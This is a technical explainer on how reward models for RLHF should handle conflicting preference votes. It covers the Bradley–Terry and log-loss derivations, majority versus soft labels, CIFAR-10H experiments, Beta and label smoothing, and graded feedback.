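# Training on conflicting preference labels: target distributions from repeated judgments

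## Why the same comparison receives opposite labels

Preference data record which of two answers to a prompt an annotator chose. The annotator, either a person or an AI system voting in a person's place, reads the prompt (a question or instruction to a language model) with two candidate answers, A and B, and marks the better one. A prompt and its two answers make a comparison, and one annotator's choice on one occasion is a judgment, or vote. Developers use these votes to train language models toward answers that people prefer. When several annotators vote on the same comparison, or one annotator votes on it twice, the votes often conflict, and whoever trains the model has to decide what to do with them.

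*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which a user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and the label records only that preference. Developers use such comparisons because politeness, tone and creativity rarely have one correct form, and because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

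### From votes to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers that people wrote. They then train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. They usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because training for high scores can lead to answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

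Votes come without scores, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write m for the margin, the score of A minus the score of B. The model's assumption is that

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 0 gives A a probability of 0.5, a margin of 0.85 gives it 0.70, and a margin of 3 gives it 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2.00 and 1.15 give the same probability as scores of 102.00 and 101.15.

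*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) spells out a model of annotators that yields the logistic formula above. An annotator's impression of an answer is the answer's score plus random noise from a fixed bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and the annotator picks the answer that makes the better impression. The model assumes that all annotators share the same scores and that every answer gets noise of the same size, so a close vote can only result from a small margin between the scores.

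Log loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual vote. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 for a vote for A and 2.303 for a vote for B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

When votes are split, no single prediction can bring the average log loss to zero. If 70% of votes favour A and 30% favour B, the best prediction is a 0.7 probability for A, which gives an average log loss of 0.611. This minimum is the entropy of the split, which would be 0 for unanimous votes and 0.693 for an even division. A model that predicts 0.9 has an average log loss of 0.765. The excess of 0.154 is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the actual split. The penalty in the last stage of RLHF is also a KL divergence, between the language model's current distribution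 over answers and its original one.

### Ten votes on one comparison

Suppose ten annotators vote on one comparison, and seven choose A and three choose B. A's vote share, f, is 0.7. This estimates the unobserved preference probability p*, which is the chance that a new vote from the intended population would favour A. With ten votes the estimate is rough. If p* were 0.5 and the votes were independent, A would still get at least seven of the ten votes about 17% of the time.

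The simplest treatment is to keep only the majority label. The training set gets one row, in which A wins, and the three votes for B are discarded. A comparison that went ten to nothing would get the same row. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) documents that typical alignment datasets reduce several votes to one majority decision, and that several prominent projects have trained on such labels alone.

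A developer can instead keep every vote as its own row. The training set then holds the same comparison ten times, with A as the winner in seven rows and B in three. In *Diverging Preferences*, a study of why annotators disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on separate rows.

The remaining option is a soft target. The comparison again has one row, but its label is the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the log loss is the average over the two outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. Fang and colleagues train their reward models this way.

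Many projects never face the choice, because they pay for only one vote per comparison. In Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries, most comparisons have a single annotator, and Halpern and colleagues could use only the 3,217 that had at least two. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, imitates typical data collection by drawing one of four available votes at random. In the running example, that procedure would record a win for B three times in ten, and the data would not show that annotators disagreed.

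### Four ways to reach seven to three

The same count can come from quite different situations. Which one produced it matters a good deal for what the label ought to be.

The three votes for B may be slips. Perhaps all ten annotators would prefer A on reflection, but three misread an answer, clicked the wrong button or overlooked a mistake. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one of the answers offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knows no number theory could easily vote for it. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the answers behind 24% of the disagreements they examined in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref, another dataset with several votes per comparison. Not all of these disagreements come from slips, since two annotators can notice the same error and weigh it differently.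 The flip rate, ε, is the chance that a recorded vote is the opposite of what the annotator prefers. For slips alone to turn a unanimous preference into a seven-to-three split, ε would have to be around 0.3, which is high.

Annotators who are nearly indifferent between two answers can give conflicting labels without making a mistake. For example, someone forced to choose between "144" and "It's 144" as answers to a multiplication question may well choose differently tomorrow. Test–retest studies measure how often this happens by showing people the same comparison twice. If each of ten annotators leans slightly toward one answer, with a 0.7 chance of picking it, the most likely split is seven to three. The Bradley–Terry model describes this source of conflict better than the others.

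How often labels conflict depends on the options annotators are given. MultiPref lets them declare a tie, and 26.32% of annotations were ties in the length-filtered version that *ResponseRank* used. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had no tie option. The mildest rating on its scale is "slightly better", so two annotators who see no difference between the answers can give opposite labels.

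Annotators may also want different things. A MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists points to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves the choice to personal taste in 53. A reader in a hurry consistently prefers the short answer, while a reader who wants help deciding consistently prefers the long one. A seven-to-three split then means that seven annotators have one stable preference and three have the other. Sometimes the prompt itself has two reasonable readings. When told to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust database server, while another displayed a database command prompt and waited for input.

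Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the usual case. By their count, factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements, and length is a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. They conclude that it is a mistake to treat dissent as noise in reward modeling. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that some disagreements are not errors. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, a single disagreement could have several, and when three of them labelled the same examples their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58 on the two datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference in length is also easy to see after the fact, but it need not have decided the vote. Still, the necklace and database examples are hard to explain as errors, and a method that treats all disagreement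 as noise will get such cases wrong.

Finally, the annotators may not have seen identical inputs. Suppose seven annotators saw A first, three saw B first, and all ten chose the first answer out of habit. The votes again split seven to three, but only because of the display order. If the dataset records the votes without that order, the labels appear to conflict on the same input.

Wang and colleagues looked for this habit in HelpSteer3, where −3 means that the first answer is much better and +3 that the second is. If neither position has an advantage, the average should be close to zero. It is −0.003 over all 40,476 comparisons and −0.128 for the coding prompts. They regard the bias as low, and the coding average is small compared with a standard deviation of 1.9. But with 8,857 coding comparisons, it is about six standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it. They point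 out that either annotators' habits or an uneven placement of the stronger models could produce such a preference for the first answer. An average near zero could also result from individual annotators having opposite habits that cancel out.

### How often votes split

Public datasets with several votes per comparison give some idea of how common such disagreement is. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has four votes on each comparison, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two scores serves as the vote. In HelpSteer3, also from Nvidia, annotators compared the answers directly.

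| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes on each | Rate of conflict or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | about 39% diverge |
| HelpSteer2, all votes | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 24% diverge |
| HelpSteer3, after filtering | 40,476 | 3 kept out of 3 to 5 | kappa of 0.890 among the kept votes |

The two percentages come from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual votes from the datasets' creators. They count a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This leaves out comparisons where annotators had only slight preferences in opposite directions, so if there are any, the share with at least one vote on each side is higher. In 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, annotators had significant preferences on both sides, which near-indifference does not explain well.

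Halpern and colleagues measured the same thing differently, by the average share of votes that went to the more popular answer. They report 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for the Reddit summaries. The MultiPref figure probably reflects indecision among annotators as well as conflict between them, because their list of possible values for that dataset includes 0.25. A majority share can be that low only if one annotator chose an answer, three declared a tie, and the ties stayed in the denominator.

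Annotators agree far more in the released versions of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 than they did during collection. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three annotators per comparison and added two more if the helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart, for an average of 3.41 annotators. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three votes in closest agreement. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped the comparisons on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. In all, the team and its contractor excluded roughly half of all annotations to reduce noise in the training signal, though they acknowledged that some of the differences reflected personal preference and not misunderstanding.

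HelpSteer3 follows a similar rule. If five annotators score a comparison −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, A wins by three votes to two. The rule keeps the three scores closest together, −2, −2 and −1, and rounds their average to −2. The comparison then enters the dataset as a clear win for A with hardly any disagreement. The kappa of 0.890 was calculated from votes that survived this selection, so it doesn't show how often the original annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues give the filtering as one reason the figure is so high.

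## What training on opposite labels teaches a model

Training a reward model with log loss on all ten votes as separate rows teaches it to predict 0.7 for A, just as a single row with a soft target of 0.7 would. The opposite labels together give the model a consistent target rather than cancelling out.

### The loss of ten votes

Write q for the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to A at a margin of m. Each vote for A adds −ln q to the loss, and each vote for B adds −ln(1 − q). For n votes with a share f in favour of A, the summed loss is

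L = −n f ln q − n (1 − f) ln(1 − q).

The entropy of the split, H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f), does not depend on the model. Subtracting n H(f) from L and adding it back gives

L = n [ f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q)) ] + n H(f).

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence from the vote share to the prediction, so

L = n [ KL(f, q) + H(f) ].

KL divergence is zero only when q equals f, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the vote share. The remaining loss is n times the entropy. In the running example, this minimum is 0.611 nats per vote (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), or 6.11 nats for all ten votes.

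The gradient leads to the same place. When the margin rises slightly, the loss of a vote for A changes at the rate q − 1, which is negative, and the loss of a vote for B changes at the rate q. For the ten votes together, that makes 7(q − 1) + 3q = 10q − 7, or in general

dL/dm = n (q − f).

Training raises the margin when q is below the vote share and lowers it when q is above. The margin stops changing at q = 0.7, where it equals ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. This is the only such point because the second derivative of the loss, n q (1 − q), is always positive.

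| Margin | Prediction for A | Summed loss, ten votes | Gradient, ten votes | Loss, majority label | Gradient, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 6.93 | −2.00 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.847 | 0.700 | 6.11 | 0 | 0.357 | −0.300 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.27 | +1.81 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 15.07 | +2.93 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

The same result holds on average when each label is a fresh draw from a population. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) derives it for preferences, showing that the expected log loss on single labels equals the KL divergence from the true preference distribution to the model's prediction, plus a constant. The labels can all be hard, each naming one winner. If p* is 0.7, correct sampling produces a win for B three times in ten on average, and the model needs those rows to learn the right margin.

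This works because log loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over several labels equals the loss on the average label. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use this in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* to show that any two labelling schemes with the same mean have the same expected loss. Suppose that 80% of a population prefers A. One scheme records a win for A 80% of the time and a loss otherwise. Another records a win for A 60% of the time and a tie, which counts as 0.5, the rest of the time. Both average 0.8, so with unlimited data both would train the same model. A loss that isn't linear in the label, or whose minimum isn't at the average label, can produce a different prediction from the same votes.

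### The majority label has no best margin

With the majority label, the loss is −ln q and its gradient with respect to the margin is q − 1. This is negative at every margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and no finite value is best. In practice the margin stays finite because training ends or because the same parameters also have to fit other comparisons, so these limits determine its final value rather than the votes.

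Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze labels across a whole dataset. In their simplest setting, several annotators label each input independently, and all follow the same logistic rule, the one used in the Bradley–Terry model. A logistic model fitted to every label recovers this rule, including the size of its coefficients. If the model is fitted to the majority labels instead, it still puts inputs on the correct side, but its coefficients are too large by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of annotators.

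A model trained on majority labels learns how often a majority favours A, rather than how often a single annotator does. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between many comparisons, each with p* = 0.7 and ten votes. If a coin flip settles ties, the majority favours A in about 90% of them. The model then predicts 0.90 instead of 0.7, which gives a margin of 2.2 instead of 0.85. Adding annotators per comparison increases the error, because the majority favours A more often while p* stays at 0.7.

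Whether the inflation matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Choosing the better of two answers requires only the sign of the margin. In the last stage of RLHF, however, training weighs the scores against a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and tripling every score has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third. A developer could correct uniform inflation by retuning the penalty, but correction is harder when the number of votes varies between comparisons, because the inflation then varies too.

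Cheng and colleagues find that when the logistic rule is correct, training on all labels locates the right direction faster than training on majority labels. With k annotators, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/k, compared with about 1/√k for majority labels. When the rule is wrong, or annotators follow different rules, extra annotators no longer reduce the variance of the all-label estimate in this way, but the variance of the majority-label estimate still falls at its slower rate. A developer who doubts the Bradley–Terry model and only wants to know which answer wins therefore has some reason to train on majority labels, though the predicted probabilities will still be too extreme.

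### Ten rows or one averaged row

Ten raw rows and one averaged row have the same best margin, but they can train different models, first because the two formats weight comparisons differently. Over a dataset, the loss on raw rows is the sum of n × KL(f, q) across comparisons, plus a constant, where n is the number of votes. The loss on averaged rows counts each KL divergence once. With raw rows, a comparison with ten votes therefore has ten times the weight of a comparison with one.

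If the model could set each margin separately, it would match every comparison's vote share regardless of the weights. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all comparisons, so it can't match every vote share exactly. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the running example from another comparison that has a single vote, for B. The raw rows then contain seven wins for A among eleven votes, and a model trained on them predicts 0.64. The averaged rows have targets of 0.7 and 0, and a model trained on them predicts 0.35. The first model ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher, although both were trained on the same votes.

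Weighting by votes makes sense when the votes are independent, since ten votes estimate p* much better than one. It makes less sense when the number of votes depends on the answers people gave. In HelpSteer2, disputed comparisons received extra votes, so the raw data would have five rows for each of them and three for each of the others. The developer can use either weighting with either format. Dividing the loss of each raw row by the number of votes on its comparison gives every comparison equal weight, and multiplying the loss of an averaged row by that number restores the weighting by votes.

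Raw votes also give noisier gradients than an averaged row, because training estimates the gradient from a small batch of rows at a time. If all ten votes are in the same batch, their gradients sum to exactly the gradient of an averaged row with weight ten. But the rows are usually shuffled into different batches. Once the model predicts 0.7, the averaged row has a gradient of zero and doesn't move the margin, while a raw vote for A still has a gradient of −0.3 and a raw vote for B has one of +0.7. These average to zero over the ten votes, but each step moves the margin, so it keeps fluctuating around 0.847 until the steps become small.

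The variance of this noise is f(1 − f), which is 0.21 in the example, 0.25 for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, derive the formula for any number of categories. They also measured the noise in a trained image classifier and found an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the annotators' disagreement. Training on single labels therefore adds the most noise on the inputs where people disagree most.

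### Inputs with a single vote

A comparison with one vote has a vote share of 0 or 1, whatever p* is. Its entropy is zero, so the model can memorise the vote and drive the loss towards zero, but only by making the margin ever larger. This is impossible for a split comparison, because a large margin greatly increases the loss on the minority votes. At a margin of 10, the three votes for B alone add 30 nats to the loss.

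Memorising a single vote is slow. At a margin of 5, the vote's gradient has fallen to 0.007, and if training adjusted the margin directly, each further unit would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Ten unanimous votes also push the margin up without limit, with ten times the gradient, so some developers smooth unanimous targets slightly away from 0 and 1.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single vote can put the wrong answer first. Three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer should win either comparison with probability 0.73. Over 1,000 votes, its share of wins against the second answer will be close to that, and the fitted margin between the two will usually be within about 0.14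 of the true value of 1. The single vote goes to the third answer with probability 0.27. If it does, minimising the log loss raises the third answer's score above the first's without limit, and a language model trained to maximise the scores would choose an answer whose true score is 0. In the other 73% of cases, the first answer is correctly ranked above the third, but the margin between them still grows without limit.

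Zhu and colleagues regard this as the root cause of a known problem with reward models: their loss on new data can rise after one epoch (one pass through the training set). The mechanism is plausible, though the example exaggerates it. Each answer in the example has its own score, whereas a neural reward model computes all scores with shared parameters. Opposite labels on similar comparisons therefore limit how far apart the model pushes the scores, as repeated votes on a single comparison do. This effect weakens as the model distinguishes the comparisons more accurately, which a large model may do very well after many passes over the same data.

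Hu and colleagues point out that in datasets with one vote per comparison, the recorded winner has an empirical preference of exactly 1 in every row. A comparison with p* = 0.55 looks the same as one with p* = 0.99. Even one soft label per comparison would help. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels with the same mean lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. If seven of ten votes favor one response, the vote share of 0.7 is a finer label than one of those votes picked at random.

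### Hard and soft labels on CIFAR-10H

The most direct test of these predictions uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people sort the 10,000 test images for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The identity also holds for ten categories, where the vote share becomes a list of ten shares.

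Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on these shares and compared them with the same classifiers trained on each image's official category. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, training on the shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut log loss from 0.7 to 0.5. In a further experiment, they drew a new hard label for each image from its human votes at every epoch. The results were nearly the same as with the shares. Log loss against the human votes on held-out images was 0.34 with the shares and 0.35 with drawn labels for the VGG network, and 0.32 and 0.31 for DenseNet. Both networks did far worse when trained on the official categories instead, with losses of 0.54 and 0.59.

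Gheibi and Ghazizadeh focused their study on this comparison. They trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, from scratch on 80% of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the rest. One version used soft labels, another used the majority label, and others used vote sampling or vote cycling. Vote sampling draws one vote per image at the start of each epoch. Vote cycling shuffles an image's votes once, then uses one per epoch, starting again when they run out. Both methods keep one row per image, so all images have equal weight and any difference from soft labels must come from how the training program presents the votes to the model.

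With all the votes available, the log loss against the human distribution was 0.505 for vote sampling, 0.510 for soft labels and 0.728 for majority labels, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). In a separate set of five runs, vote cycling scored 0.494 and vote sampling 0.504.

The KL divergence from the human distribution to the predictions in the study was 0.352, 0.356 and 0.575, in the same order. Subtracting it from the log loss leaves 0.154 for every method, which is the average entropy of the human votes and the part of the loss that training cannot remove. Accuracy was only slightly lower with majority labels (85.7%) than with soft labels (86.9%), and most of the disadvantage of majority labels is in the probabilities. Their calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence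 and observed accuracy, was 0.070, compared with 0.019 for soft labels. Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, in which the predicted winners are roughly right but the confidence in them is too high.

To simulate sparse data, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also drew a few votes per image from the full distribution, trained on those, and measured the loss against the full distribution as before.

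| Votes per image | Soft labels | Vote sampling | Vote cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Hard labels did better at every number of votes, and so did a second version of vote cycling with a different shuffle. This is consistent with the identity, which concerns the training loss and where its minimum lies. Two methods can share that minimum and still reach different models after 200 epochs. With five votes the target is inaccurate, and the researchers suggest that single labels help most where that target is furthest from the full distribution. Their evidence for this is weak, with correlations of about 0.05 to 0.16. Randomness alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, because vote cycling follows a fixed order and does about as well as sampling.

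The advantage of hard labels over soft labels is uncertain. Each figure in the table averages only five runs. In nine of the twelve comparisons (three hard-label methods at four numbers of votes), all five runs favoured the hard labels, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, the smallest possible with five runs. No individual result is significant after correction for twelve tests, because the strongest would need a p-value below 0.0042, which requires at least eight runs. The soft-label loss also rises between 25 and 50 votes, although more votes should help. Variation between runs is probably about as large as the differences between methods. But the large gap between majority labels and everything else is much more certain.

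Another of their experiments bears on memorisation. The loss was 0.503 when the program drew a new vote for each image at every epoch, and it rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when the program kept each vote for 5, 10 and 50 epochs. At 50 epochs per vote, training used only four draws per image, which left the network plenty of time to fit each one. A dataset with one vote per comparison, repeated throughout training, is the extreme case.

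There is also some evidence from text. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using CIFAR-10H and two text datasets with tasks such as judging politeness and whether one sentence follows from another. On each dataset, models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as those trained on majority labels. Their KL divergence from the annotators' distribution was also 32% lower on average.

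None of these experiments involves preferences between answers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10 has an official category, and people mostly agree on it. The average entropy of their labels is 0.154, a quarter of the entropy of a seven-to-three split. The sparse votes were also drawn at random from a large pool, whereas a real project with five votes per comparison may get them from five people with unusual habits.

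The number of epochs matters even more to anyone copying the method. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh recommend vote cycling as the default when individual votes are available, but they trained their network on each image 200 times. Developers often train reward models for a single epoch to avoid the overfitting that Zhu and colleagues describe. In one epoch, vote sampling and vote cycling would each use only one of the ten votes, and three times in ten that vote would be for B. A soft target and ten separate rows both use all ten votes in a single epoch.

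## Turning votes into a target distribution

A soft target of 0.7 uses all ten votes, but it is still only an estimate of p*. Building a target means estimating p* from a few votes or from a substitute for them.

### How far off a vote share can be

If n annotators vote independently and each favours A with probability p*, the vote share is right on average. Its standard error is

√( p*(1 − p*) / n ).

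With p* = 0.7 and ten votes, the standard error of the vote share is 0.145, so a seven-to-three split is compatible with any p* from about 0.4 to 0.9. Halving the error takes 40 votes per comparison, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84.

Datasets with repeated votes often have only three to five per comparison. If p* is 0.7, three votes come out 3–0 for A 34.3% of the time, 2–1 for A 44.1%, 2–1 for B 18.9%, and 3–0 for B 2.7%. So the three votes are unanimous 37% of the time, and the majority favours the less preferred answer 21.6% of the time.

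Small samples also make annotators look more decided than they are. The entropy of a three-vote share averages 0.40 over those four outcomes, compared with 0.61 for the true share of 0.7. A model that fits every share closely will therefore tend to learn margins that are too large. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which tries to match AI judges to human ratings, uses the annotators' raw shares as its target and acknowledges that they may differ from the population's.

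### Adding imaginary votes

A prior can correct for this. Before any votes come in, suppose that p* was drawn from a symmetric Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its one parameter, a, sets the shape. At a = 1 every value of p* is equally likely, and a larger a favours values near 0.5. After k votes for A out of n, the average of the updated distribution is

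(k + a) / (n + 2a).

The formula adds *a* imaginary votes to each side. Log loss is linear in the target, so training on this average is the same as averaging the loss over all plausible values of p*.

With a = 1, a 3–0 vote gives a target of 4/5, or 0.80, and a 30–0 vote gives 31/32, or 0.97. The target in the running example falls from 0.70 to 8/12, or 0.67. The last column of the table shows label smoothing, the more common remedy, applied to the majority label.

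| Votes for A and B | Vote share | Beta target, a = 1 | Majority label, smoothed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 30–0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 70–30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The imaginary votes help most when real ones are scarce. If p* is 0.7, they reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error of a three-vote target from 0.26 to 0.18, and that of a ten-vote target from 0.145 to 0.125. But they also pull every target toward 0.5, which makes targets less accurate when people really do agree. If p* is 0.98, the error of a three-vote target rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

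The right value of a depends on how often annotators agree. Under this prior, two votes on the same comparison match with probability (a + 1)/(2a + 1), so a developer can measure the agreement rate and solve for a. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that crowdworkers agree only about 60% to 70% of the time. Those rates correspond to a = 2 and a = 0.75, and a 3–0 vote would then give a target between 0.71 and 0.83. The developer has to measure agreement on unfiltered votes, because data filtered for agreement, like the released HelpSteer3, would give far too small a value for a.

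### Label smoothing and the model's own prediction

Label smoothing replaces a hard label of 1 with 1 − α and a hard label of 0 with α. For a recorded win for A, the loss becomes

−(1 − α) ln q − α ln(1 − q),

and the best margin is ln((1 − α)/α), which is 2.20 at α = 0.1. This stops margins from growing without limit. But the method softens a lone vote exactly as much as thirty unanimous ones.

A developer can also smooth the vote share, which gives (1 − α)f + α(1 − f). If every comparison has n votes, this is identical to Beta smoothing with α = a/(n + 2a), so the two methods differ only when the number of votes varies. With one vote per comparison, a = 1 means α = 1/3, which is much more smoothing than the 0.1 in the table. The same expression gives the expected vote share when annotators' votes flip at a rate of α, but flip-rate correction is meant to undo that softening.

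Both methods pull toward 0.5, which ignores what the answers say. A reward model that has learned from thousands of other comparisons may have a better starting guess, q₀. Treating that guess as s extra votes gives the target

(k + s q₀) / (n + s).

Suppose A wins by three votes to zero and s is 2. A prediction of 0.9 gives a target of 0.96, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 0.68. A prediction of 0.5 gives 0.80, the same as the Beta target with a = 1.

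Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the vote entirely with a prediction. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders, averaged the ten score gaps between the recorded winner and loser, and used the logistic function of that average as the soft target. On the training set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of rated dialogues, the average gap was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, even though the models had been trained on those labels. In one such comparison, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The recorded winner is "That's a tough one", and the loser lists several strategies. The average gap is −5.86, so the target for the recorded winner is 0.003, which almost completely reverses the vote.

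To check the gaps, the team had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, then sorted the comparisons by gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 16.4% of the time in the group with the lowest gaps, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. The reward models evidently identified many labels that GPT-4 would also reject, but GPT-4 may share their biases. The method can't distinguish a hurried reader who sincerely prefers a short answer from someone who clicked the wrong button. Counting the prediction as a fixed number of votes limits the damage, because a prediction counted as two votes has little effect on a comparison with thirty real ones.

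### Ties and graded answers

Many annotation forms allow more than two answers, and the log loss accepts any label between 0 and 1. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), which ranks language models by AI judges' votes, scores a win for the first answer as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and fits all three with log loss. If six annotators choose A, two declare a tie and two choose B, the target is (6 + 1)/10, or 0.7, the same as for seven votes to three. Dropping the ties would give 0.75.

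Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer loses some information. Ten ties and a five-to-five split both produce a target of 0.5, although the ties suggest indifference and the split may come from two groups with opposite preferences. This hardly matters for a reward model that gives each answer a single score, because it can only represent either case as a score difference of zero.

Graded answers need a number for each grade. One natural scale gives "better" a 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. Suppose four of the seven votes for A are "better" and three are "slightly better", while two of the three votes for B are "slightly worse" and one is "worse". The target is then the average score, (4 + 2.25 + 0.5)/10 = 0.675.

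"Slightly better" is hard to interpret. Suppose that two answers are identical except that B has a typo. Nearly everyone would prefer A and call it slightly better, so the vote share would be close to 1.0, but the graded target would be 0.75. The grade describes how strongly each person prefers A, whereas p* is the share of people who would choose it.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed a general theory of ordinal (graded) feedback in 2024, suggest defining the grades in the annotation instructions. Their guideline tells annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the first answer. Each grade is then a prediction of other people's votes and can be used directly as the target probability. But predicting votes is harder than stating a preference, and people may well overestimate how many others share their taste.

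### What finer labels buy

The theory of Liu and colleagues needs one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. Whatever scale the annotators use, the average label on a comparison must equal p*:

E[label | prompt, answers] = p*.

The name comes from Francis Galton's account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The condition allows individual annotators to be far off, as long as their errors cancel out. When annotators only choose between A and B, it adds nothing to the usual assumption that each vote favours A with probability p*. It does add a restriction for graded labels, which the typo example violates.

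If the condition holds, finer labels are less noisy. With p* = 0.7 again, a single binary vote is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.21. If the scale also allows 0.5, the annotator can report 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. The mean is still 0.7, but the variance drops to 0.06. On a scale of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the annotator can report 0.8 two thirds of the time and 0.5 one third of the time. The variance is then 0.02, about the same as that of the average of ten independent binary votes.

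The proof that this helps a reward model uses the same idea. Replacing a label of 0.8 with 1 four times in five, and with 0 otherwise, turns a fine label into a coarse one. The coarse label is the fine label plus noise that averages to zero. A model chosen after the noise appears can fit it, so the noise can raise the Rademacher complexity (how easily models can fit random noise) but never lower it. A lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data, but the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular model improves.

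To test the theory, Liu and colleagues needed comparisons with a known p*, so they simulated them. They scored the answers in Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public preference dataset, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then divided the gap between each pair of scores by a temperature, applied the logistic function, and treated the result as the true p*. They drew two-level, three-level and five-level labels from p*, using the nearest grades on either side of it, and trained two small reward models on each kind of label. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, on held-out comparisons and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of preferred and rejected answers.

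| Labels | Variance at p* = 0.7 | Llama 3.2 1B, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.21 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 0.06 | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
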